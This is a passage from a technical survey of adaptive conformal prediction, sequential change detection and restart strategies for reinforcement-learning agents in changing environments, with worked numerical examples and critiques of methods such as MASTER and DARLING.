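The right side goes to zero as T grows. The proof relies only on the agent's ability to force a hit or a miss, so it doesn't assume a stationary process or a correct model. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal coverage because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

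The average miss rate can take a long time to settle. With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, its deviation from the target is at most 181/T after T steps, so the guarantee still allows a miss rate of 28% after 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing a deviation of at most one percentage point takes 18,100 steps, or about 72 years of trading days. The first 23 predictions could all miss before the interval became unlimited. A γ of 0.05 reduces this to three, but makes the interval width fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

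### Choosing the step size

Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size depends on how fast the right working level changes, which the agent doesn't know. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapts the step size to the data. Other methods combine predictors with different step sizes, or use betting strategies that don't need a step size.

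Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, ask how much is lost by enforcing such a guarantee if the data turn out to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Even if an agent knew this distribution and gave each prediction a 10% chance of missing, its number of misses over 10,000 predictions would have a standard deviation of 30. A rule that kept the count within five of 1,000 would therefore often have to force a hit or a miss.

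If the average miss rate must stay within κ·T^(−β) of α, a larger β means tighter control. Each prediction's error is the distance between α and the probability of a miss, given the past data. The smallest possible total of these errors grows like √T for β up to ½ and like T^β above that. The constraint therefore increases the total error by at most a constant factor until it becomes tighter than the natural variation in the number of misses.

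The method that achieves this uses ordinary conformal sets unless one more miss or hit would break the constraint. The agent then predicts every possible outcome to avoid a miss, or the empty set to avoid a hit. The adaptive rule with decreasing steps does worse, with a total error of order T^((1+β)/2). For β = ½ and a million predictions, its error is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for the first method, ignoring constants. The adaptive rule also accumulated more error in 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps, at all three values of β tested.

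These comparisons assume that nothing changes. Decreasing steps, like the falling gain of a Kalman filter, slow adaptation to changes that come late. Suppose the agent adds 0.9/√t directly to its half-width after each miss, and a change requires the half-width to grow from 0.5 to 0.9. This takes five consecutive misses if the change comes at step 100, and 45 if it comes at step 10,000. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift while enforcing a constraint for every data sequence.

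### A safety filter for a simulated car

Several recent papers use adaptive conformal inference in control. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026), for example, combines it with control barrier functions, which are constraints that keep a system inside a safe region.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to a vehicle with two controllers, one that pursues the task and a backup trained for safety. A learned function predicts a safety value for the task controller's next action, and the vehicle later compares that prediction with an updated value. The filter lowers each prediction by a margin based on past overestimates, and switches to the backup if the result is too low. After enough misses the margin becomes infinite,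 so the backup takes over.

In the simpler of two simulations, each run lasted about 600 steps. With random disturbances to its speed and steering, the car spent an average of 2.4 steps below the safety threshold, compared with 3.4 with a fixed-margin filter. The table shows results from the harder simulation, averaged over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Policy | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
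| Task controller only | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed margin | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.1, the adaptive filter was about seven times safer than the fixed one but made modestly less progress. However, the learned safety function determines what counts as unsafe, and it can be wrong. The backup also has no safety certificate. Huriot and colleagues call their result a soft guarantee.

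Their theorem limits misses as a share of all steps. They also state the same limit for just the steps when the task controller is in charge, but this does not follow from the theorem. If that controller is in charge for half the steps and every miss happens during them, a miss rate of α over all steps means a rate of 2α for that controller.

### When a single miss is costly

An average miss rate can also hide failures concentrated in one kind of situation. Suppose one stop in ten is from top speed, and the braking agent's intervals cover every slow stop but miss every fast one. The overall miss rate is exactly the 10% target, so the adaptive rule does not widen the intervals any further, even though they miss every stop where a miss is most dangerous.

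The guarantee also concerns only outcomes the agent observes, so it does not show that the model's parameters, such as the slopes in the braking model, are right, or how an untried action would turn out. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates the level only in rounds when the agent sees the outcome, and its guarantee applies to the average over those rounds. A robot that avoids the shortcut therefore never widens its range for the shortcut. A robust planner that compares many actions still needs a set of models with coverage.

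Choosing a very small α does not solve the problem. At ten predictions per second, α = 0.001 still allows an average of 36 misses per hour. With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.001, the first miss makes the interval unlimited for about 800 steps, or 80 seconds. With α = 0, the level can never rise, so after enough misses the interval becomes permanently unlimited. An unlimited interval does not help a planner that doesn't already have a safe fallback.

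Feedback is therefore most useful when misses are frequent, do little harm and are quickly visible, as in weather forecasting. A dangerous system can sometimes create such misses by predicting a quantity it can safely get wrong and keeping a reserve. If a vehicle predicts its stopping distance to within 0.1 but always leaves another 0.5 free, it can miss that range by up to 0.5 and learn from the error without a collision. But the size of the reserve again depends on an assumption about the largest possible error, and feedback cannot guarantee that this assumption holds.

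## Detecting a change from confidence sets

An agent that widens its set after misses does not learn whether the environment changed or its model never fitted well. A change detector instead monitors a stream of observations and raises an alarm at some step τ to signal that the data no longer come from the process that produced the earlier ones.

An alarm when nothing has changed is a false alarm. The average run length is the expected value of τ when no change ever occurs. If a change occurs after step T, the detection delay is τ − T. Quicker detection brings more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with data whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after step 500 and whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. With an alarm threshold of 2, the detector found the change 60 steps after it occurred. With a threshold of 1, it would have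 raised a false alarm at step 112.

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed the standard way to balance false alarms against detection delay. As the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, he fixed a minimum average run length and looked for the detector with the smallest expected delay in the worst case, over all change times and all data before the change.

A detector can have a long average run length and still raise false alarms early. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives an example of a detector that raises a false alarm at step 1 with probability ½ and otherwise at step 7, so its average run length is 4.

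### Cumulative sums and likelihood ratios

The classical cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, assumes that the agent knows the distribution of the data before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁. It computes

W(n) = max{ 0, W(n−1) + log( f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n) ) }

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. If the mean shifts from 0 to 1 and the noise is normal with unit variance, the log ratio is x − ½. W therefore tends to fall by ½ per step before the change and rise by ½ per step after it. Because W never goes below zero, a long quiet period does not build up a deficit that later evidence has to overcome.

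Setting b to the logarithm of the desired average run length is enough to achieve it. The detection delay is about b/D, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, and no detector can do much better when the required run length is large. For a run length of 1,000 steps and D = 0.5, b is 6.9 and the delay is about 14 steps. For normal data, D is half the squared shift, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect.

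When the agent doesn't know the new distribution, it can use a generalised likelihood-ratio test, which tries every possible new parameter and every possible starting time:

G(n) = max over k of max over θ of Σ log( f_θ(x_i)/f₀(x_i) ), summed over i = k, …, n.

If the old mean is unknown too, the agent can compare averages before and after each possible change time. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, use the largest value of

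(1/σ)·√(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂))·|average of the first n₁ − average of the last n₂|,

where σ is the noise scale. With 100 old observations, 15 new ones, σ = 1 and a shift of 1, this is typically about 3.6.

### Starting a new confidence sequence at every step

Both tests above work best when the agent can write down the distribution of its data. A confidence sequence often requires less. It is a series of sets that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true parameter. The intervals of Howard and colleagues are an example. An agent can check the sets after every observation without losing the guarantee, which is not true of ordinary 95% intervals.

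The simplest detector keeps one such sequence and raises an alarm when two of its sets do not overlap. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α. However, a long stable history dilutes the new data, which slows detection. In the earlier example of a jump from 0 to 1, this detector takes about 310 steps to detect the change at α = 0.05.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, avoid the dilution. At each step, their detector does the following:

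1. It starts a new confidence sequence that uses only the current observation and later ones.
2. It updates every sequence that it started earlier, keeping only points that the sequence has never excluded.
3. It raises an alarm if all the current sets together have no common point.

With the interval formula of Howard and colleagues and α = 0.001, this detector typically raises the alarm about 34 steps after the jump. By then, the lower bound of the sequence that began at the jump is 0.170, which is above the oldest sequence's upper bound of 0.167. Unlike the empty-set test for bounded noise, this test can raise an alarm by chance even if every assumption holds.

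### Why the average run length is at least 1/α

Suppose the true parameter is θ₀ and nothing changes. As long as every active sequence contains θ₀, they have a point in common and there is no alarm. An alarm therefore cannot come before τ₀, the first step at which some sequence excludes θ₀.

Now give each sequence a score of 0 until it excludes θ₀ and 1/α afterwards. A sequence excludes θ₀ with probability at most α, so its expected score is at most 1. Only τ₀ sequences have started by step τ₀, so their expected total score is at most E[τ₀]. But at least one of them has just scored 1/α. Therefore

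1/α ≤ E[total score at τ₀] ≤ E[τ₀] ≤ E[τ].

Since τ₀ is random, the middle step requires each new sequence to keep its coverage whatever the earlier data were.

The same scores limit early false alarms. By step t the detector has started t sequences, so the probability of a false alarm by then is at most αt. With α = 0.01, it is at most 10% within ten steps. Ramdas's example exceeds this limit, since a run length of 4 would allow a probability of only ¼ at the first step. Ramdas calls a running score with this property an e-detector. Ramdas also proves that any alarm rule obeying a slightly stronger limit, which covers stopping times that may depend on the data, is equivalent to an e-detector crossing a threshold. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also adds limits on early false alarms to the usual requirement on their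 average.

An average run of 100 steps before a false alarm is short for many machines. At ten observations per second, it allows a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and limiting them to one per day would require an α of about 0.0000012. An agent can instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α by giving the nth sequence a failure probability of 6α/(π²n²), since these probabilities add up to α. However, the detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs.

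### The delay bound

Let w(n) be the greatest width of a set after n observations, and let Δ be the size of the shift. Define u as the smallest n for which

w(T) + w(n) < Δ.

Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the expected delay is at most 3u/(1 − α), provided the first sequence still contains the old parameter at the time of the change. This condition holds with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof divides the data after the change into blocks of u steps. If the confidence set built from a block's data contains the new parameter, it cannot overlap with the set from before the change, because the two sets' widths add up to less than the distance between the old and new parameters. The detector can therefore finish a block without raising an alarm only if that block's set excludes the new parameter, which has probability at most α. If the new data are independent of one another and of the old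 data, these probabilities multiply, so long delays are very unlikely.

For illustration, let the width be 4/√n, with a shift of 1 and α = 0.01.

| Stable steps before the change | Width of the first set | u | Bound on expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0 | none | none |
| 25 | 0.8 | 401 | 1,215 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 45 | 136 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 26 | 79 |

After 100 stable steps, the second set must be narrower than 0.6, which takes 45 steps, so the bound is 3 × 45/0.99, or about 136 steps. After 16 stable steps, the first set alone is as wide as the shift, so the theorem gives no guarantee, however long the agent waits.

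The bound allows for the worst positions of the parameters within their sets. If both sets were centred on the true values, they would separate after seven steps in the 100-step case and after 17 in the 16-step case. The factor of 3 is also larger than necessary when α is small, since adding up the block probabilities gives an expected delay of only about 46 steps. The theorem is more useful for determining when the agent has enough stable data than for predicting the actual delay.

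### The earlier version with backward sequences

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a detector that keeps one forward confidence sequence, starting from the first observation. At each step it also builds a new sequence backwards, from the latest observation to the first. It raises an alarm when the forward and backward sets have no point in common. After a change, the early forward sets are computed only from data collected before the change, and the short backward sets only from data collected after it.

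The older detector has the same delay bound as the newer one, but its guaranteed average run length is only 1/(2α) − 3/2. At α = 0.01 this is 48.5 steps, compared with 100 for the newer detector. The older detector's backward sequence must also be valid when the data come in reverse order, which usually requires independent observations. The newer detector can handle dependent data if its forward sequences can.

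The backward version also estimates the time of the change as the point when the forward and backward sets are farthest apart. In one simulated run, the mean rose from 0 to 0.4 at step 800, and the alarm came at step 1,264. Across several kinds of data, the average delay scaled as the inverse square of the shift, as the theory predicts.

### Adding up evidence from different starting times

A sequence contributes nothing to the alarm until it excludes a parameter completely, which wastes evidence that falls just short. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, add the evidence up instead. For each distribution R that the data might have followed throughout, and each starting time s, they compute a measure M(R, s, t) of the evidence against R in observations s to t. If R is true, the expected value of M is at most 1 whenever the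 agent stops. Their detector raises an alarm when

min over R of Σ M(R, s, t), summed over s = 1, …, t,

reaches a threshold A, and its average run length is then at least A.

They compared it with the repeated confidence sequences in 4,000 simulated runs, with A = 1,000 and a change after 500 steps. For a shift of 1, the average delay was 17.3 steps instead of 28.5, close to the theoretical benchmark of 13.8. For a shift of 2, it was 5.2 instead of 6.3. Both methods were much faster than the delay theorem suggests, since with the interval formula of Howard and colleagues it would guarantee only a delay of about 960 steps for a shift of 1.

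An agent that keeps a sequence for every starting time makes about 50 million updates in its first 10,000 steps and about 500 billion in its first million. The backward detector is worse in one of its applications, where total computing time grows as the cube of the number of steps. The agent can save time by considering only recent starting times or by starting sequences less often. For a shift in the mean of normal data, an existing algorithm for the likelihood-ratio test discards starting times that can never become the best explanation. Its average computation per step grows only as the logarithm of the number of observations.

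### Small changes, drift and dependent data

A shift smaller than the width of the first set has no delay guarantee. With a width of 4/√n, a shift of 0.1 requires more than 1,600 stable steps before the change. Better methods cannot fully remove this limit, because data with a very early change look like data with no change at all. Saha and Ramdas prove that if the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm is α, and the detector must allow for any old and new distribution in its class, it detects a change from P to Q after T steps with probability at most

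(T·D(P ‖ Q) + log 2) / log(1/α).

For a shift of one standard deviation after two steps and α = 0.01, this is 37%.

A missed change can also make later ones harder to find, which Gafni and colleagues call endogenous confounding. Suppose the mean is 0 for 50 steps, 0.4 for the next 50, and 0.2 after that. If the agent misses the first change, its average over the first 100 steps is 0.2, the same as the new mean, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the second change. Their detector is designed to ignore small or brief shifts, which add little prediction error, and to find larger ones quickly.

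Gradual drift has no single change time. Suppose the mean rises from 0 by 0.001 per step, and each set is the average of its n observations plus or minus 2/√n. Ignoring chance variation, the repeated-sequence detector raises an alarm after about 476 steps. The intersection of its sets excludes the current mean from about step 238, so an agent that used this intersection as its uncertainty set would be wrong for roughly 240 steps before the alarm.

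Dependence between observations can cause false alarms. Suppose each noise value equals 0.8 times the previous one plus a fresh random error. Long averages then have three times the standard deviation of averages of independent noise with the same variance, so sets that assume independence are only a third as wide as they should be. In *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026) first subtract the predictable part of each observation, here 0.8 times the previous observation, and then apply a likelihood-ratio test. A shift of 1 in the original data becomes a shift of 1 in the first adjusted observation and only 0.2 in later ones, and the test accounts for this pattern. The computation per step grows only logarithmically.

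The agent has to estimate the dependence from an initial period without changes. If that period is short, false alarms may come too early. In simulations for *Sequential Change Point Detection in High-dimensional Vector Auto-regressive Models* (2024), run lengths could fall short of their target when training data were limited, and data with more variables needed longer training. *CHASM* (2026) presents a detector for data that depend on their own past and on one another. Saha and Ramdas also give a version of their detector for detecting a change in the transition probabilities of a two-state Markov chain.

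### When an alarm means that the model is wrong

The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the detector's assumptions are true. By a standard approximation, the average run length in the CUSUM example with b = 6.9 is about 6,400 steps if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as the detector assumes, but only about 54 steps if the standard deviation is 2. The detector of Gafni and colleagues also depends on the assumed noise scale σ, because halving σ doubles its statistic but leaves the alarm threshold unchanged.

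Frequent alarms are a first sign that either the environment changes often or an assumption is wrong. Suppose an agent uses repeated sequences with α = 0.001 and starts afresh after each alarm. If nothing changes and the assumptions hold, the probability of an alarm within 100 steps is at most 10%. The probability of five alarms in a row, each within 100 steps of the last restart, is then at most 1 in 100,000.

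To decide between these, the agent can shuffle its stored observations many times and run the detector on each shuffled copy. A real change depends on the order of the data, so shuffling usually removes it. If the alarms are just as common in the shuffled copies, the assumed noise is probably too small. Some conformal methods test directly whether the order matters, without a model of the data before or after the change. But shuffling also removes dependence between observations, so this dependence can look like a change. The agent should remove the predictable part first, as Fan and colleagues do, and shuffle what remains.

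An error in the model's structure is harder to recognise. In the braking example, the agent fits a straight line to a curve. Suppose the vehicle makes all its stops at speeds between 0 and 0.5 for one month, then at speeds between 0.5 and 1 the next. The best-fitting slope θ rises from 0.375 to 0.80, and a detector that monitors θ will eventually raise an alarm, although the brakes have not changed. The agent should therefore compare stops at matching speeds. The average distance at speed 0.5 is 0.25 in both months, whereas worn brakes would have increased it. If the two periods have few speeds in common, the vehicle may need to make some extra stops from low speeds.

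An agent can also monitor a wrong model without constant false alarms. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) tracks the score, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. At the pseudo-true parameter, the score averages zero as long as the process is stable, even if the model is wrong. A change that moves the best fit makes the average nonzero. In the braking example, the score is proportional to speed × residual, which averages 0 in the slow month and 0.25 in the fast one. The chart would correctly signal a change in the data, but the agent would still need the comparison at matching speeds to find out whether the brakes had changed.

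Weaker assumptions prevent some misleading alarms. Saha and Ramdas have a version for normal data that does not require the noise variance. For a shift of one standard deviation and an average run length of 1,000, dropping this requirement raises the theoretical delay from about 14 steps to about 20. *Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2025) uses confidence sequences that allow for frequent extreme values.

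If the agent knows roughly how wrong its model could be, it can design the test to allow for that error. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) shows that, under certain conditions, it is enough to design the test for the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart. For example, if the old mean could be anything up to 0.2 and the new mean is at least 0.8, the agent runs CUSUM as though the mean went from 0.2 to 0.8. For an actual change from 0 to 1 and a run length of 1,000, this test has a delay of about 23 steps, compared with about 14 for CUSUM designed for that exact change. *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (Molloy, 2020) extends this approach to detectors that must also identify which kind of change occurred.

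Sometimes the distinction depends on what the agent measures. If a braking model leaves out road conditions and it starts to rain, the model's coefficient changes, whereas a model that included wetness would need no change. The agent cannot tell from its braking data which description is better until it also records whether the road is wet.

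## Restarting a learning agent after a detected change

A change detector can find changes only in the data it receives, and a learning agent's actions determine that data. A good learner soon tries inferior actions only rarely, so it can miss a change in one of them. Suppose a bandit agent has tried an inferior action 16·log n times after n rounds. Between round 10,000 and round 100,000, it tries that action only about 37 more times, or once every 2,400 rounds. The agent's ordinary rewards soon provide evidence of a change if its preferred action gets worse, but they stay the same if a neglected action gets better.

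### The price of probing

An agent can look for such changes by scheduling probes, which are trials of actions it would not otherwise choose. Suppose the delivery robot takes the main road, which gives a reward of 5, because the shortcut gives only 3. Near the end of a run of 100,000 trips, the shortcut's reward rises to 8. The robot probes the shortcut once every m trips and needs five probes after the change to detect it. Each probe before the change forgoes a reward of 2, for a total of about 200,000/m. Detecting the change takes 5m trips and forgoes 3 per trip, or 15m.

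| Trips between probes | Cost of probing | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 150 | 20,150 |
| 115 | 1,739 | 1,725 | 3,464 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 15,000 | 15,200 |

An interval of about 115 trips is best. With N changes in T trips, the lowest total loss grows like √(NT). But the robot would have to know N and the size of the changes in advance to choose the best interval.

### Restarting on a schedule

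An agent can restart at fixed times instead of waiting to detect a change. RestartQ-UCB, an algorithm by Mao, Zhang and colleagues, does this in episodic decision processes with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. It learns action values Q without estimating transition probabilities. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm and two weaknesses of its restarts.

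RestartQ-UCB starts every value estimate at its maximum possible value, which is H − h + 1 at step h if each reward is at most 1. As data arrive, it replaces an estimate with a new optimistic one only if the new one is lower, so estimates never rise between restarts. If an action improves, its estimate can therefore stay too low, much as an intersected uncertainty set cannot readmit a parameter it has excluded. A restart returns every estimate to its maximum.

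The number of periods between restarts is

D = S^(−1/3)·A^(−1/3)·Δ^(2/3)·H^(−2/3)·T^(1/3),

where T is the number of steps and Δ is the combined variation budget for rewards and transitions. With five states, five actions, five steps per episode and 50,000 steps in total, a budget of 1 gives about four periods and a budget of 8 gives about 17. The dynamic regret is of order (S·A·Δ)^(1/3)·H·T^(2/3). The agent must know Δ, and each restart erases everything it has learned, even if nothing has changed.

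### MASTER and the dispute over its proof

MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021, needs no budget. It runs a learner designed for a fixed environment and restarts it when the rewards appear to violate the learner's regret bound. It also starts extra copies of the learner at random times, so that fresh exploration can reveal changes. If the bound on average regret over n episodes falls like 1/√n, then in a block of 1,024 episodes, a 16-episode copy starts with probability 1/8 at each of 64 evenly spaced times.

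Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, calculate that MASTER's test cannot trigger in their tabular setting before about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes, or roughly 460,000 years at a million episodes per second. This is partly because the safety margins in MASTER's analysis multiply the learner's average regret bound by 6·(log₂T + 1)·log(T/δ), which is about 1,400 for T = 50,000 and δ = 5%. As long as the resulting margin exceeds the largest possible reward, no sequence of rewards can violate it.

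Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in the regret proof. A central lemma uses the probability that a copy starts at a particular time, given that no alarm has yet ended the block. The proof assumes this equals the original probability, 1/8 in the example. But copies can cause alarms, so they argue that conditioning on no alarm changes the probability and makes the random starts dependent on one another. They doubt the proof can be easily repaired. If they are right, the rates mentioned earlier for Wei and Luo's method lack a valid published proof, although the rates could still be correct.

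The objection may not be decisive, because a random draw that takes effect only at time t cannot have caused an alarm before t. If the draws can be handled in order in the proof, the absence of earlier alarms should not change the next draw's probability. The calculation of 10¹⁹ episodes does not depend on whether the objection is correct.

### DARLING step by step

DARLING, the alternative that Gerogiannis and colleagues propose, tests the environment's rewards and transitions directly. It can use any suitable learner designed for a fixed environment, and works as follows:

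1. In ordinary episodes, the learner chooses the actions and updates itself as usual.
2. Once every ⌈1/α⌉ episodes, the agent runs a probing episode in which it picks every action uniformly at random. The learner does not use these data.
3. For each state, action and step it visits while probing, the agent adds the reward to a history for that combination. It also keeps one history for each possible next state, adding a 1 if it arrives there and a 0 if it doesn't.
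4. It applies a change test, such as the generalised likelihood-ratio test, to each updated history.
5. If any test finds a shift in the mean, the agent erases the learner's estimates and all the histories at the end of the episode, then begins again.

With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, the agent monitors 100 reward histories and 1,000 transition histories. Keeping the probing data separate prevents the learner's preferences from affecting which actions appear in the detector's data.

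The probing rate after k − 1 restarts is

α = √(k·S·A·H) / (2·√T·log²T),

where T is now the number of episodes. The number of restarts so far stands in for the unknown number of changes, so the agent probes more often in an environment that seems to change more.

### What any restarting agent must lose

Up to logarithmic factors, DARLING's dynamic regret with N changes is of order √(S·A·H³·N·T). Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better order on every such problem. Their result is the first lower bound of this kind for piecewise stationary episodic processes. MASTER's published bound is larger by a factor of H.

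The lower bound comes from hiding one slightly better combination of state, action and step in each stable period. There are about S·A·H combinations, so in a period of n episodes the agent tries at least one of them no more than about n/(S·A·H) times. If that combination improves the chance of reaching a rewarding state by about √(S·A·H/n), the agent cannot reliably detect the improvement from so few trials. Missing it reduces the reward by about H·√(S·A·H/n) per episode, or √(S·A·H³·n) over the period. Summing over N + 1 equal periods gives the bound.

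An agent that knew every change time and restarted an optimal learner at each one would have regret of the same order. The guarantee is still weak when changes are frequent. For the example above, with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, the regret bound over 50,000 episodes with 9 changes is about 34,000 out of a possible 250,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 659 changes, the bound exceeds that maximum.

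For linear decision processes with d features, the upper and lower bounds are both of order d·√(H³·N·T), apart from logarithms in the upper bound. At each step, the agent monitors d state-action pairs whose features are linearly independent. It monitors the expected features of the next state instead of a separate probability for every state.

### Separation and reachability

DARLING's upper bounds require each stable period to be long enough for the agent to detect the previous change and then collect a new baseline. In the tabular case, random probing must also reach every relevant state with probability at least p. If a test needs n samples of one state-action combination, the agent has to run about A·n/(p·α) episodes, where A is the number of actions and α is the fraction of episodes used for probing. If reaching a state takes 20 correct choices between two actions, random probing gets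 there about once in a million probing episodes.

In the linear case, random actions must produce each of the d monitored pairs with probability at least p = 1/(2d) at every step, so together these must make up at least half of the pairs the random policy produces. After each restart, the agent first runs 32·A·d·log(128·A·H·d·T/p) episodes to find them. In one of the benchmarks, with 7 actions, 10 features and 10 steps, this would take about 56,000 episodes, more than the 50,000 in the whole run. The experiments used a quicker selection rule.

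### The experiments with DARLING

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on five tabular and five linear problems, with an average of about 9, 76 or 659 abrupt changes in 50,000 episodes. In a typical benchmark, the combination lock, the agent chooses between two paths and must take the correct action at every step. One path ends in a reward of 1 and the other in 0.25, and each change swaps the two rewards. DARLING collected the most reward on both kinds of problem at all three rates of change, and also performed well under gradual drift. It took 0.83 milliseconds per episode in tabular problems and 1.67 in linear ones.

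These results don't establish that probing caused DARLING's advantage. For the combination lock, which has 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, the published formula with natural logarithms gives one probing episode in about 5,200. A run without restarts would have only ten probing episodes, and each adds at most one sample to any history. The test used in the experiments needs at least 14 samples to raise an alarm, even if a probability jumps from 0 to 1. If the experiments followed this schedule exactly, the probes alone could not have triggered the first restart. In that case, the advantage may have come partly from DARLING's base learner, which differs from RestartQ-UCB's.

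### DAL, the version for bandits

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to bandits in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*. Their method, DAL, combines a bandit algorithm, a change detector and a schedule of forced trials. It probes a small set of M actions whose rewards are enough to reveal a change. In a linear bandit with d features, any d actions with linearly independent features suffice, because a change in the parameter must change the mean reward of at least one of them.

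If the bandit algorithm's regret in a fixed environment is R(n) after n rounds, DAL's regret without contexts is of order

(N + 1)·R(T/(N + 1)) + G·√(M·(N + 1)·T),

apart from logarithms, where G is the largest gap between mean rewards. For linear bandits this gives about d√(NT). The guarantee again requires detectable changes that are far enough apart.

Before the first restart, one probing cycle takes 2·√(M·T)·log²T rounds. With ten probes (M) and a run of 50,000 rounds (T), the cycle lasts about 166,000 rounds, more than three times the whole run. To observe each probe 20 times before the first change and 20 times after it, the agent would need a run of about 20 billion rounds.

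In the experiments with finite action sets, the detector therefore also monitored the rewards from the learner's own choices. DAL had lower regret than competing methods across nine kinds of bandit and also did well on nine real datasets. But in the synthetic linear problems, each change redrew the whole parameter, so the preferred arm's reward usually changed too. An improvement confined to an arm the learner has abandoned would be much harder to detect.

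Gerogiannis and colleagues also compared DAL with a discounted algorithm that was given the true amount of drift. With the slowest drift, the discounted algorithm had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one kind of bandit and 3.4 times in another. With fast drift, it had lower regret than DAL in two of the three kinds tested, because the old estimates became wrong before DAL could reliably detect a change.

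An agent can detect changes sooner by favouring probes whose data already suggest a change, instead of cycling through all probes evenly. One version does this while still trying every probe in each block. In a detection test over 50,000 rounds, it reduced the average delay from 1,624 rounds to 1,030 and raised the number of detected changes from 5.1 to 6.3 out of 9.3, which still left about a third undetected. In the main comparison, with runs of a million rounds, it reduced regret by 13%.

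### Keeping part of what the agent has learned

After an alarm, DARLING and DAL erase everything they have learned. In several of DARLING's benchmarks, only the rewards at two locations change, while the rules for moving between states stay the same. Nonaka and colleagues tested three ways to avoid unnecessary relearning.

| Restart | When it happens | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | At a chosen restart time | Every learned value, raised by the largest possible change |
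| Adaptive | When relearning promises more reward | Nothing, unless combined with a partial restart |
| Selective | When new targets meet a rule based on the variation budget | All values except those on the path to the affected action |

A partial restart raises each value by at most

Δ_r + ½·Δ_p·(largest optimal value at a later step),

where Δ_r and Δ_p are the variation budgets for rewards and transitions. Suppose the learned value of an action is 0.6, the budgets are 0.2 and 0.4, and no later value exceeds 1. The new value is then 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0, whereas a full restart in a five-step episode would raise it to 5. The agent has less optimism to unlearn. However, the result is a valid upper bound only if the budgets are correct and the learned value had not fallen below the lowest optimal value since the last restart.

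An adaptive restart estimates whether relearning would pay off. Let W be the number of episodes the agent initially needed to learn, and n the number of such windows left in the run. The agent restarts if

r_C·n < r_L + r_B·(n − 1),

where r_C is its reward in the latest window, r_L its reward during initial learning, and r_B its best reward in any window. If these are 80, 20 and 100, it restarts only if more than four windows remain, because otherwise it has too little time to recover the cost. This rule cannot detect a neglected action that has improved, since the agent's own reward does not fall. Nonaka and colleagues suggest combining it with occasional scheduled restarts.

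A selective restart compares the latest target for a state-action pair with the target from the previous visit. If the difference is within a limit based on the variation budget, the agent raises or lowers the values of the actions that led there and leaves its other estimates unchanged. The size of the adjustment is an unproven heuristic.

Adaptive and partial restarts together reduced dynamic regret relative to RestartQ-UCB by 45% in a combination lock that changed every 1,001 episodes, and by 74% in randomly generated processes. Selective restarts reduced it by 91% in the lock, but they used a different base learner, and the experiments did not include that learner without restarts. The selective method also began to accumulate regret after several thousand episodes. Each test used only five runs per method, and both partial and selective restarts used the variation budget, which is rarely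 known in practice.

### Missed changes, false alarms and lost knowledge

Suppose a robot learning a route over n trips accumulates about 10·√n in regret. Over a stable period of 10,000 trips, that is 1,000. A false alarm halfway through makes the robot learn the route twice, over 5,000 trips each time, which raises the total to 1,414, adding 414. Missing an improvement of 3 per trip at the start of the period could add 30,000, about as much as 72 such false alarms.

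This favours a sensitive detector, but only up to a point. If false alarms interrupted the robot every 100 trips, its regret would rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Some real changes are also too small to justify a restart. Ignoring a loss of 0.02 per trip would add 200 to its regret over the period, less than the 1,000 added by relearning everything.

DARLING's proof makes a much more pessimistic assumption about false alarms: the agent may lose all the reward in a period if an earlier alarm was false or late. The proof therefore requires the probability of each error to be below 1/T. This protects the guarantee but delays detection, because each test needs more evidence. An agent that keeps some of its knowledge when it restarts loses less from a false alarm, so it can use a more sensitive test.

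Detection errors also affect a robust agent's safety. A false alarm makes the agent unnecessarily cautious, and a missed change leaves it relying on an uncertainty set that may exclude the truth.

### Restarting with the same wrong model

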